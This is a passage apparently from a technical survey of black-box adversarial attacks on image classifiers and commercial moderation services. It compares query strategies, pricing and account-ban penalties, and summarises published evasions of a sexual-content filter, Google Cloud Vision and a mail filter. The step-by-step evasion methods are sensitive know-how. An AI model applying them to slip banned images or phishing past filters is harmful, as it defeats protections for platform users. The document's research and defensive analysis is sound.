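The number of flagged queries depends partly on how the attacker measures the distance to the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. Each floor stands for a point on the line from a misclassified image to the original, and a broken egg stands for a flagged query. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks.

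Suppose the attacker wants to locate the boundary to within 1/1000 of the line's length. They have three options:

- A binary search takes about 10 queries, and on average half of them land on the forbidden side.
- A line search starts at the misclassified image and moves towards the original in steps of 1/1000. It stops at the first flagged query, which may take up to 1,000 queries.
- A two-stage search first takes about 32 large steps. After the first flagged query, it goes back one large step and covers that stretch in small steps until a second query is flagged. This takes up to about 63 queries.

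The table prices these searches with c₀ = 0.001 and c_flagged = 1.

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 5.01 |
| Line (at most) | 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Two-stage (at most) | 63 | 2 | 2.06 |

At these prices, the line search and the two-stage search cost almost the same in the worst case. If the boundary is halfway along, the line search needs only 500 queries and costs 1.50. The two-stage search is safer when the attacker doesn't know the prices, because it costs less than binary search whenever the penalty for a flagged query is more than about 18 times the base cost.

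This trick works only for measuring distances. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT spend most of their queries on single checks in random directions around the boundary, and about half of those checks will be flagged whatever the attacker does. To avoid the forbidden side, the attacker would need to know which way the boundary faces, which is what the checks are meant to find out. These checks therefore yield about two bits of information per flagged query, while a line search with a tolerance of 1/1000 yields about ten. OPT can benefit most from the trick because it measures distances almost exclusively.

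Debenedetti and colleagues built new versions of these attacks around line searches. Their HopSkipJump also replaces the single checks with OPT's distance measurements. Their RayS stops a line search early once the distance has fallen by a tenth, often without any flagged query. The table shows the median number of queries to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10, or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 for RayS, on a ResNet-50. The total queries for the new versions are approximate because they are calculated from the published ratios. The last two columns give the cost when c_flagged is 1 and c₀ is 0.001 or 0.0001.

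| Attack | Flagged queries | Total queries | Cost, c₀ = 0.001 | Cost, c₀ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 4,985 | 4,976 |
| OPT with line searches | 686 | 1,670,000 | 2,360 | 850 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 955 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump with line searches | 611 | 1,130,000 | 1,750 | 720 |
| RayS | 244 | 328 | 244 | 244 |
| RayS with line searches | 103 | 390 | 103 | 103 |

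Line searches greatly reduce the number of flagged queries RayS makes, while adding almost nothing to its total. The reduction is much smaller for the ℓ2 attacks. HopSkipJump with line searches makes about a third fewer flagged queries than the original, but over a million more queries in total, so it is cheaper only when a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. In theory, OPT's estimator with line searches needs fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump's by a factor that grows with the square of the number of coordinates. In measurements, HopSkipJump made 1.4 times as many flagged queries as OPT with line searches.

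### A test on a commercial filter

The commercial filter that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked detects sexual images. They ran both versions of RayS on 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe. The filter rated each image from 1 (highly unlikely to contain adult content) to 5 (highly likely), and they counted an image as flagged if it was rated 4 or 5.

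The original RayS attack needed 225 queries to reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The version with line searches needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The changes were easy to see but left the sexual content recognisable.

Every query to the detector cost the same, and sending sexual images carried no penalty, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the penalties from the rules of social networks. In 2023, Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If seven flagged uploads use up one account, the attacker needs about 25 accounts per image with the original RayS and 12 with line searches. Meta also let users put up to 1,000 photographs in one album, and X allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these limits, the researchers estimated that a flagged query hurts an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

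That range matters for the ℓ2 attacks because it includes HopSkipJump's break-even point of about 3,300. The estimate is rough and depends on how fast the attacker can open new accounts and how long they are willing to wait. A platform may also ban accounts that send many similar queries, even if no query is flagged.

### Adjusting the search to the price

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that using line searches assumes ordinary queries are nearly free. By their estimate, HopSkipJump with line searches makes about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. An attacker who opens a new account whenever the old one reaches its daily limit of 2,400 posts would need about 400 more accounts for the ordinary queries. The ratios that Debenedetti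 and colleagues published imply about 190,000 ordinary queries per 100 flagged ones, which would still take about 80 accounts. On these assumptions, a flagged query uses up only 240 times as much of an account as an ordinary one, and the original HopSkipJump needs far fewer accounts than the version with line searches. Instead of opening new accounts, a patient attacker could keep posting from the same ones for months.

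Salmani and colleagues propose attacks that adjust to any ratio between the costs of flagged and ordinary queries. They first change how the attacker searches for the boundary. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an ordinary one, each query splits the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, with the short part on the permitted side. With c = 1 this is a binary search, and with a very large c it becomes a line search. With c = 9, the attacker tests a point a tenth of the way along, so only about one query in ten is flagged. Locating the boundary to within 1/1000 then takes about 21 queries, two of them flagged, and costs as much as about 38 ordinary queries, compared with 50 for a binary search. Salmani and colleagues found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method when flagged queries cost 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones.

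Their second change is to the single checks that HopSkipJump uses to estimate which way the boundary faces. They centre the random changes on a point slightly inside the permitted region instead of on the boundary, so fewer cross to the forbidden side. The rare flagged answers carry more information, so they get more weight. If 90% of the checks are permitted, each flagged one counts nine times as much as a permitted one. This keeps HopSkipJump's efficient estimator, which Debenedetti and colleagues had given up to use line searches.

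Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% in some settings, mainly in how much smaller the changes to the image are at the same total cost, not in the number of queries. The gains are small when flagged queries cost two to five times as much as ordinary ones. When they cost 100 or 1,000 times as much, the second change alone reduced the median ℓ2 distance by about 40%. The adapted attacks also beat HopSkipJump with line searches when flagged queries cost at least 10,000 times as much, and even when ordinary queries were free. The method assumes the boundary is nearly flat close to the current point, and it adds a setting the attacker may have to tune for each target.

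### What a commercial service charges

An attacker who queries a paid image service may pay only the fee, with no penalty for flagged queries, because customers are expected to send it forbidden images. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists content moderation, which checks images for nudity, violence and similar material, at $0.001 per image for the first million images a month and $0.0008 for the next four million. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists explicit content detection as free for the first 1,000 images a month and $1.50 per 1,000 after that.

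At Amazon's price, the 225 queries that RayS needed against the commercial detector would cost 23 cents, and the 311 queries with line searches would cost 31 cents. By this measure, the attack with more flagged queries is the cheaper one. HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries on the ResNet-50 would cost $1.75, and the 9,600 labels that Papernot and colleagues used to train a substitute would cost $9.60. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries per image would cost only $1,160. AWS offers new customers up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 images.

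Penalties for flagged queries greatly increase these costs. If an account costs the attacker $7 to replace and lasts for seven flagged uploads, each flagged query costs $1. The original RayS attack would then cost about $172 per image, and the version with line searches about $79. Query fees would make up less than 50 cents of either total.

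## What each kind of answer gives away

The company that runs a classifier decides how much each answer reveals. It can return every score, the top few, rounded scores, a grade, a bare label or nothing. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses one term, "query access", for most of this range. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and receive predictions, either labels or confidence scores. But one targeted attack on an image network took over 200 times as many queries with only labels as with all the scores.

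NIST's 2025 edition also warns that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, without proof, so new attacks may defeat them. NIST published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, and on ways to mitigate those attacks. The draft still sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge.

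### The top few scores

Returning only the top few scores barely hinders an untargeted attack. Until the attack succeeds, the original class is first on the list, so the margin is the first score minus the second. An attacker who sees the top two scores can therefore run Square Attack as before. With only the top score, the attacker can still lower the original class's score, as SimBA does, but can't see which other class is closest.

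The limit matters more to an attacker who wants a particular wrong class, such as "grand piano" in the ZOO test, because a class that starts with a tiny score won't be on the list.

Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem in the paper that introduced the NES attack. Their partial-information attack starts from the other end, with a picture that already gets the wanted label:

1. Take a photograph of the target class, and clip every coordinate to within 0.5 of its value in the original image.
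2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score with NES, and take a step that raises the score.
3. If the step pushes the target off the list, try a shorter one. If even the shortest step fails, loosen the limit slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise tighten the limit by 0.001 and repeat, until it reaches the perturbation budget and the target is the top label.

Suppose the three-weight service returned only the winning label and its score. (With two classes, one score reveals the other, but the steps are the same.) The original is (1, 1, 1), and the attacker starts from (−1, 1, 1), which the service labels B. Clipping each value to within 1 of the original gives (0, 1, 1), still B, with a score of 0.62. Clipping to within 0.7 would give (0.3, 1, 1), which is A, so the attacker first raises B's score by moving to (0, 1.3, 0.7). Clipping to within 0.7 then gives (0.3,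 1.3, 0.7), which is still B. Another step leads to (0.3, 1.6, 0.4), and clipping that to within 0.5 gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), also B.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest version, in which the attacker sees only one label and its score. On Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, the attack made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class for 93.6% of 1,000 images. It took a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as the NES attack needed with all the scores.

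They then attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels per image. Several labels could score above 80% at once, so the scores were not probabilities. The original photograph showed skiers, and "dog" was not among its labels. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to look like the skiers while keeping "dog" on the list. The final image scored 91% for "dog" and 87% for "dog like mammal".

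This was a single demonstration with ε = 0.1, twice the perturbation limit of the Inception test, and Ilyas and colleagues give no query count for it. The service also returned "snow" at 84%, along with "winter" and "ice", so a program that read the whole list would still have found signs of the real scene. An earlier version of the paper, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), includes an untargeted attack that lowers the highest score of any label similar to "gun", so it can't succeed merely by replacing one label with a near-synonym.

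Nobody seems to know how much a top score helps a targeted attacker. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this setting and compared it with the partial-information attack, allowing up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack did much better as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat both for most of the range. An attacker can always ignore the score, so a service that returns the top score is at least as exposed as one that returns only the label. Attacks designed for the top-few setting were less developed than label-only attacks when Suya and colleagues tested them, so the query counts for those attacks make the setting look safer than it is.

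### Rounded scores and coarse grades

Guo and colleagues assume in SimBA that the scores vary continuously. A service can break this assumption by rounding them.

At (1, 1, 1), the three-weight classifier gives A a score of 0.8176, which rounds to 0.82. The service returns 0.82 as long as the true score is between 0.815 and 0.825, which corresponds to a margin between 1.483 and 1.551. The margin starts at 1.5, so it must fall by 0.017 or rise by 0.051 before the attacker sees any change. The table shows how far the attacker has to move each coordinate.

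| Coordinate | Weight | Smallest visible change towards B | Smallest visible change away from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | lower by 0.009 | raise by 0.025 |
| Second | −1 | raise by 0.017 | lower by 0.051 |
| Third | 0.5 | lower by 0.034 | raise by 0.101 |

An attacker who tests steps of 0.001 therefore learns nothing, but one who tests steps of 0.04 towards B sees a change for every coordinate. In a network, the larger steps would measure the slope less accurately.

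Rounding hides much more when the classifier is confident. At (6, 1, 2), the margin is 12, and the service returns 1.00 until the true score drops below 0.995. The attacker would have to lower the first coordinate by 3.35 to see the returned score change, more than half of the 6 needed to reach the decision boundary.

Small steps often change an image network's scores even less. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) measured how much random test steps changed a network's scores. On Inception v3, steps of 0.00001 changed a score by 0.00000005 on average, which is 1/200,000 of one unit in the second decimal place (0.01). On a small CIFAR-10 network, steps of 0.001 changed a score by 0.0002 on average, or 1/50 of that unit.

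Aithal and Li found that rounding worked poorly as a defence, although these figures suggest that it should stop gradient estimation completely. They recommended random noise instead. An attacker can bypass rounding in at least three ways, the simplest of which is to make larger changes to the input, as Square Attack does.

The attacker can also look for the exact point where the rounded score changes. The change from 0.82 to 0.81 always happens at a true score of 0.815, so it works like a decision boundary, and the attacker can find it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In the table, the distances towards B are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. With labels alone, the attacker in the same example had to measure distances of 0.75, 1.5 and 3 to learn this. A service that rounds to two decimals has about a hundred such boundaries,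 and one of them is usually much closer to the input than the real decision boundary.

A third way is to repeat the query with small random changes and average the answers. The changes are necessary because the service rounds the answer to an identical query the same way every time. Suppose the attacker randomly shifts the first coordinate of (1, 1, 1) by up to 0.02 in either direction. About 29% of the answers will be 0.81 and the rest 0.82. If the attacker first lowers the third coordinate by 0.01, the share of 0.81 answers rises to about 35%. Averaging lets the attacker detect a change that a single query would have missed, but it takes roughly 400 queries at each of the two points to tell 29% from 35% reliably.

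A coarse grade is a rounded score with fewer steps. Google's explicit-content detection, for example, returns one of five grades, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If the three-weight service returned grades that changed at scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, lowering the first coordinate by 0.057 would move the input down a grade, while changing the label would require lowering it by 0.75. An attacker could therefore work down one grade at a time. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial filter, they used its five grades only to tell whether an image was flagged.

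A ranked list of labels without scores has a similar effect. Ilyas and colleagues mention photo-tagging apps such as Google Photos, which label pictures without giving scores. If the labels are listed in order of likelihood, an attacker can see the target class move from fifth to fourth place. Each swap shows that one hidden score has just overtaken another.

### The label alone

Ilyas and colleagues' third attack estimates a score from labels. It makes 50 copies of the current image, randomly changes each coordinate by up to 0.001, and queries every copy. A copy gets a higher value the higher the target class ranks on the returned list, and the attack uses the average value in place of the missing score. If the service returns only one label, the average depends only on the share of copies that get the target label. An image with 40 of its 50 copies labelled "dog" is probably further inside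 the "dog" region than an image with 30.

The rest of the attack is the same as the partial-information version, but the shrinking limit now also keeps the image close to the boundary, where the 50 copies get different labels. Deep inside the target region, all of them would get the target label, and their average wouldn't show which direction is better.

The table compares the three settings on the same Inception v3 network, with randomly chosen target classes and ε = 0.05. The label-only test used 100 images and the others used 1,000. The last column applies the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for Clarifai's nudity detector, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

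| Answer | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 | $6,470 |

The attack with no scores took 54 times as many queries as the attack with one. Nearly all of this increase comes from having to rebuild each score from the labels of 50 copies. An NES gradient estimate takes 50 queries when the attacker can see the target's score, and 2,500 when each score has to be rebuilt. Both attacks made about 1,000 of these estimates, if we ignore the queries that check whether the target is still on the list.

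The 2.7 million figure therefore reflects one inefficient way of using labels. HopSkipJump and later attacks use each label directly as the sign of a random direction, which takes one query where Ilyas and colleagues used 50. In untargeted attacks, newer label-only methods such as DPAttack have nearly closed the gap.

The gap is still wide for targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores almost always succeeded. They also report a rate of over 30% for their top-score version of Square Attack but don't say how many queries it took, so the figure is hard to reconcile with SignFlip's lead in their own comparison. Withholding scores seems to give real protection against an attacker who needs one particular wrong class, but much less protection to a content filter, where the attacker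 can use any permitted label.

### No direct answer

An attacker who gets no answers has to rely on transfer. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai that used several ImageNet networks as substitutes and sent no queries while searching. Only 18% of its targeted examples worked on the service.

Later transfer attacks do better, but the attacker can't tell when to stop. Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks against a DenseNet-201 and checked the target after each step, which a real attacker in this position couldn't do. One attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% as it ran longer. The substitutes were fooled almost immediately, so an attacker watching only them would have stopped far too early. But the success rate of an untargeted attack on an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the substitutes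 kept rising. The attacker could have chosen which image to use by getting a yes or no from the target on a few candidates.

Few services can avoid giving any answer, because people can see what happens to their inputs. A mail filter doesn't tell the sender its decision, but a spammer can open an account behind the same filter and see where the message ends up. A social network reveals its decision when a post appears or disappears. In both cases, the attacker gets a label, though perhaps slowly.

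Sometimes a service accidentally reveals more than a label. Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, the lines of technical information that mail programs usually hide but any recipient can open. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers sent emails through the filter and used the scores to train a copy of it. From the copy they learned which features of an email mattered, and then wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. The public catalogue of security flaws lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634.

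The attack resembles the one Papernot and colleagues ran on MetaMind, but scores contain more information than labels, so the attacker learns more from each email. An attacker without suitable data may still need many queries to copy a classifier. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million to copy an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Anyone attacking a mail filter has plenty of realistic emails to start with.

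### Why hiding scores doesn't remove errors

The three-weight service gives the input (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) the label B, whatever kind of answer it returns. Withholding the scores makes this mistake harder to find but doesn't correct it. Researchers learned to distinguish hiding mistakes from correcting them when a series of defences failed against attackers who had the model's weights.

Many of those defences used gradient masking, which makes the gradient flat, random or undefined. The standard attacks could not use such a gradient, so the classifier looked robust. Aithal and Li give defensive distillation, classifiers built from functions without gradients, and random changes to the input or the network as examples. Attackers defeated almost all of these soon after publication. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients.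 They broke six of those completely and one partly.

Attackers could get around the masking in several ways because the adversarial examples were still there. They could average the gradient over many random draws, which removes the effect of the randomness. They could replace a function with no gradient with a smooth one that behaves similarly. They could also make the adversarial example on a substitute model, or ignore the gradient and use the labels instead, as the Boundary Attack does.

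Withheld scores are harder to recover than masked gradients. An attacker with the weights can undo the masking on their own computer, while an outsider has to use queries to recover each piece of missing information. Hiding scores is therefore a reasonable way to make an attack take more queries. But the attacker has to run the search only once for each input they want to get through. If it takes a million queries to get one banned picture past a filter, the attacker can upload the same file again without another search, and so can other people.

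To find out whether a defence only hides adversarial examples, a company can attack its own classifier with full access to the weights. If the examples are as easy to find as they were before the defence was added, the defence has only hidden them.

### What honest users lose

Scores let customers choose their own thresholds. Suppose showing a forbidden image is nine times worse for a children's website than blocking a harmless one. If p is the probability that an image is forbidden, the site should block it when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. An art archive with the opposite priorities would block only above 0.9. A service that returns only a label applies the same threshold to both. Amazon's image moderation returns a confidence score with each label and lets customers set the minimum score for the labels they see.

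This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten images scored 0.1 is actually forbidden. Defences that distort scores can worsen calibration. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that its defence raised the expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between scores and actual accuracy, by an average of 1.3% or 1.8% depending on the settings, and acknowledges a trade-off for applications that rely on accurate confidence. Rounding to two decimals distorts scores less, since it moves each one by at most 0.005. If a service withholds scores, customers can't check its calibration.

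Outside auditors lose even more when a service returns only labels. Suppose an auditor tests whether a filter treats posts in a certain dialect more harshly by submitting pairs of posts that differ only in dialect. If the dialect raises the score by 0.03, an auditor who sees scores can measure the shift in every pair, but one who sees just labels notices it only when the two posts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, that happens in about 3% of pairs, so the auditor needs around 33 pairs to see a single difference. Attackers also change one thing and watch how the answer changes, so a service that makes this harder for attackers also makes it harder for auditors.

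Withholding scores also makes appeals harder. Someone whose post a filter removed has a better argument if the score was 0.51 than if it was 0.99. A company with limited staff could use the scores internally to review borderline cases first, but the person appealing can't check that a human looked at a close call.

A service doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. A social network that buys image moderation can see the scores, while the person uploading a picture learns only whether it stays up. The network could also give scores to registered auditors, with a limit on queries, and show an uploader the score only after a final decision. Hiding scores from uploaders fails if an attacker can find out which moderation service the network uses, because they can then open their own account with that service and use its scores to search for mistakes.

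## Tests against commercial services

Most of the query counts so far come from networks that researchers downloaded and ran themselves. Attacking a commercial service is harder because the attacker usually doesn't know the training data or the full list of labels, the service compresses or resizes images before it classifies them, and the owner can replace the model at any time. Only a few groups have published attacks on such services, and much of that work is several years old.

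### Cloud image services in 2019

Two groups tested cloud image services on a large scale in 2019. One attacked the detectors that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba run to find violence, pornography and politicians in images. Ordinary image processing got past them nearly every time. The group also designed four attacks that use semantic segmentation, which identifies the pixels belonging to each object, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time. The other group attacked general image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Simple image transformations almost always succeeded, and a method called image fusion succeeded more than 98% of the time.

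These rates aren't comparable with those of Square Attack or HopSkipJump, because the attacker accepted any wrong answer and could change the image far more than the ε limits used in laboratory tests allow.

Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, note that rotating or shifting an image is often enough to change a service's label, but that a targeted attack, which seeks a particular wrong label, needs some estimate of the gradient when ε is small. Their attack, PRISM, starts with a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original image, as Ilyas and colleagues' partial-information attack does. PRISM estimates the gradient from about ten downloaded networks, so it queries the service only to check whether the image still gets the wanted label.

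In laboratory tests with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, PRISM succeeded on 95% of 100 images against ResNet-152, with a median of 8 queries. Against Inception v3, which has a different design from all the substitutes, it succeeded on 69%, with a median of 11. Juuti and colleagues also tried switching methods when one failed, starting with a single transferred image and using NES only as a last resort. Against ResNet-152, this combination succeeded on every image and averaged 1,419 queries, while NES alone succeeded on 91% and averaged 34,689.

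Juuti and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, using the photograph of skiers that Ilyas and colleagues had gotten the service to label as a dog. They aimed for the label "Canidae", the dog family, with the same ε of 0.1. In May 2019 the attack took about 500 queries on average and cost about $0.60. They estimate that the attack by Ilyas and colleagues took about 20,000 queries, which would have cost $26 at the same prices.

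Even 500 queries is many times the laboratory medians. Part of the increase comes from PRISM querying Google with every intermediate image, which takes at least 40 queries. In the laboratory, it sent its first query only after reaching the perturbation budget. Most of the rest probably comes from the substitutes, which were trained on different photographs and used different labels.

By March 2019, the adversarial example that Ilyas and colleagues had published 15 months earlier no longer fooled the service, and Juuti and colleagues say that Google had retrained the model in between. Their own attack needed about 400 queries with ε = 0.05 in January 2019, but about 500 in May, even with twice that perturbation budget. An attacker therefore can't rely on a saved adversarial example to keep working, although repeating the search cost less than a dollar. These results all concern one photograph,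 so they don't show how much more robust the service had become in general.

The success rates and query counts from 2019 apply to the services as they were then, and the providers may have replaced their models in the seven years since. Later tests had mixed results. BASES needed only a few queries per photograph on Google Cloud Vision, but the commercial filter that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked was harder to evade than their laboratory models.

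### What happens to an image before the model sees it

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that query attacks are less effective against cloud services than research papers suggest. Papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but mostly on local models. The fuller version of this work, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström's *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), identifies three mistakes in earlier tests:

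- Skipping the encoding. Test programs usually add the change directly to the raw pixel values. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression can remove part of the change.
- Sending impossible images. The Bandits attack doesn't clip its trial images while it estimates the gradient, so some pixel values fall below 0 or above 255. A real service won't accept them.
- Resizing too early. Some test programs shrink the photograph to the network's input size and then change it. This assumes that the attacker knows the input size, and it leaves fewer pixels to search over.

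The third mistake can matter a great deal. Suppose a service shrinks a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224. Simple bilinear interpolation, a common method, computes each new pixel from the four nearest original pixels, so it uses at most 4 × 224 × 224 = 200,704 of the original million. Changing the other 800,000 or so has no effect on the scores. If an attacker estimates gradients from random directions, most of each change therefore falls on pixels that don't affect the scores. The attacker could avoid some of this waste by shrinking the photograph before the search, if the service accepts small files.

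To measure how encoding and resizing affect attacks, Wu and colleagues built a cloud service, DeepAPI, which runs VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 on Microsoft's cloud platform. They attacked the same networks through DeepAPI and on a local computer. This comparison is a good way to isolate those effects, but it doesn't test a commercial classifier, whose training data and labels would be unknown.

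Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per image, with ε = 0.05. Bandits succeeded much less often through the service than on the local models. Square Attack also succeeded less often and needed more queries. SimBA succeeded on about 5% of images in both settings, so the cloud service doesn't explain its low rate. SimBA averaged 1,665 queries in Guo and colleagues' original test, so a limit of 1,000 would stop many attacks before they finished.

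Wu and colleagues also point out that a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds to answer one query, while a local network on a graphics card can answer more than 100 a second. But cloud platforms spread requests over many machines, so an attacker can save time by sending several queries at once. The table shows the response times Wu and colleagues measured on two commercial services and DeepAPI.

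| Service | One query | 20 queries sent together | Average per query in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 0.45 s | 1.12 s | 0.06 s |
| Imagga | 1.69 s | 21.97 s | 1.10 s |
| DeepAPI | 0.54 s | 1.69 s | 0.08 s |

At the speed of Google's service, 1,000 queries sent one after another would take about seven and a half minutes. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack needed 2.7 million queries, which would take two weeks, or less than two days in batches of 20. Wu and colleagues consider the practical threat limited because producing several adversarial images could take hours. Time is a problem for researchers, whose tests on 100 images took 120 hours, but it matters much less to an attacker who only needs to get one banned picture past a filter.

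Parallel attacks weaken the case that slow answers protect a service. Attacking several images at once cut the total time to about a fifth, with little effect on the success rate. New versions of the three attacks also test several changes to the same image at once. In one example, the new version of Bandits succeeded where the original had failed after 1,000 queries.

### Unequal comparisons between attacks

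Some flaws in published tests make attackers look weaker than they are. Suya and colleagues sorted their 164 attacks by what each one assumes about the attacker: whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. Papers often compare a new attack with an older one that assumes less, and credit the new method with the whole improvement.

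The ODS-RGF attack, then considered the state of the art, uses substitute models to choose the directions it tests. It had beaten Square Attack, which uses no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack access to the same four substitutes in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, sent those to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images whose examples failed to fool the target. Combining these two older methods cut Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117, about a tenth of the 1,242 that ODS-RGF needed.

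Other assumptions make attackers look stronger. Many transfer attacks use substitutes trained on the same data as the target, or on very similar data. Anyone attacking a proprietary service is more likely to have plenty of data that only partly resembles the owner's. Suya and colleagues found little research on this case, although they consider it perhaps the most relevant one in practice. The gap between PRISM's laboratory results and its results on Google Cloud Vision shows how much this mismatch in data can matter.

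Papers on transfer attacks also tend to give every method the same number of steps, even though some methods take much longer per step. In one comparison, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But it ran nearly twice as fast, so it did better when both had the same time. Suya and colleagues argue that time is the better measure, since an attacker wants the highest success rate their resources allow and has no reason to stop after a fixed number of steps.

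### What researchers let the attacker assume

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticize the assumptions researchers make about attackers. They say that reviewers expect a new defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it and can query it freely, but accept attack papers with only a vague account of how anyone could carry out the attack. A deployed classifier is one part of a larger system, and passwords, access controls and activity logs may stop an attacker before the classifier's mistakes matter.

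Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a hospital system that detects staff who open patients' records without good reason. A nurse or doctor hides the improper request by making extra requests for other records. The attacker has full access to the detection model and knows at least part of the hospital's access log. They calculate that 30% of one week's log would be 24,749 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Anyone with the model and the full log would probably need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector.

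Eykholt and colleagues argue that query attacks are easy to notice. They ran Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and found an adversarial example in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries. Many of these queries were nearly identical. When they added a detector that compared each query with recent ones and ended the attack at the first match, Square Attack succeeded in only 24 trials. The test had a single user, though, and an attacker who uses several accounts is harder to recognize.

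This criticism applies best to internal systems such as the hospital's. Anyone can open an account with a commercial image service and send it pictures, so an attacker needs no special access to begin. However, the service may monitor for suspicious queries, and laboratory tests usually don't include such monitoring.

### Demonstrations and incidents

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers carried out three of them. One is the Proofpoint case, in which two researchers copied a mail filter using the scores it leaked. In another, researchers at the security company Kaspersky tested the company's own malware detector. They sent it descriptions of harmless and malicious files, trained a substitute on its yes-or-no answers, and used the substitute to make malware that evaded the detector. In the third, researchers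 found source code and passwords belonging to Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to obtain information about the model, but the case involved no evasion.

In the fourth case, in 2018, two fraudsters in China used a deepfake app to turn photographs of real people into lifelike images, then fed these to a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. The system accepted the false identities, and the fraudsters' shell company issued fake tax invoices. The system apparently didn't limit their attempts. Eykholt and colleagues count this as a real evasion attack but describe it as closer to brute force, and it doesn't seem to have involved any of the search methods from the research literature.

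*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) tested ways to evade the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which reports millions of phishing attacks a week. Researchers have also attacked the classifiers that guard language models, using those classifiers' answers.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that criminals use such methods. In a talk about the paper, Apruzzese (2023) said the team had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that runs a deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples fell close to the detector's decision boundary, where classification was uncertain. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the study found small traces of deliberate evasion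 but no use of known adversarial attacks. The phishers had relied on simple tricks such as blurring or cropping images and misspelling words.

This is useful evidence about what phishers do, but it has two limitations. The sample contained pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, though it might include the result of a label-only attack that ends close to the boundary. The absence of gradients also doesn't rule out query search, since Square Attack and SimBA don't compute gradients either. A phisher who blurs a logo, checks whether the page gets through and tries again is doing a crude random search by hand, and the finished page wouldn't show how many attempts came before it.

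*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the ones that work best (fuzzing) instead of computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that look for intruders in network traffic, repeats the point that nobody has concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds that outsiders can't normally query these systems, so the most practical attacks make simple changes without feedback.

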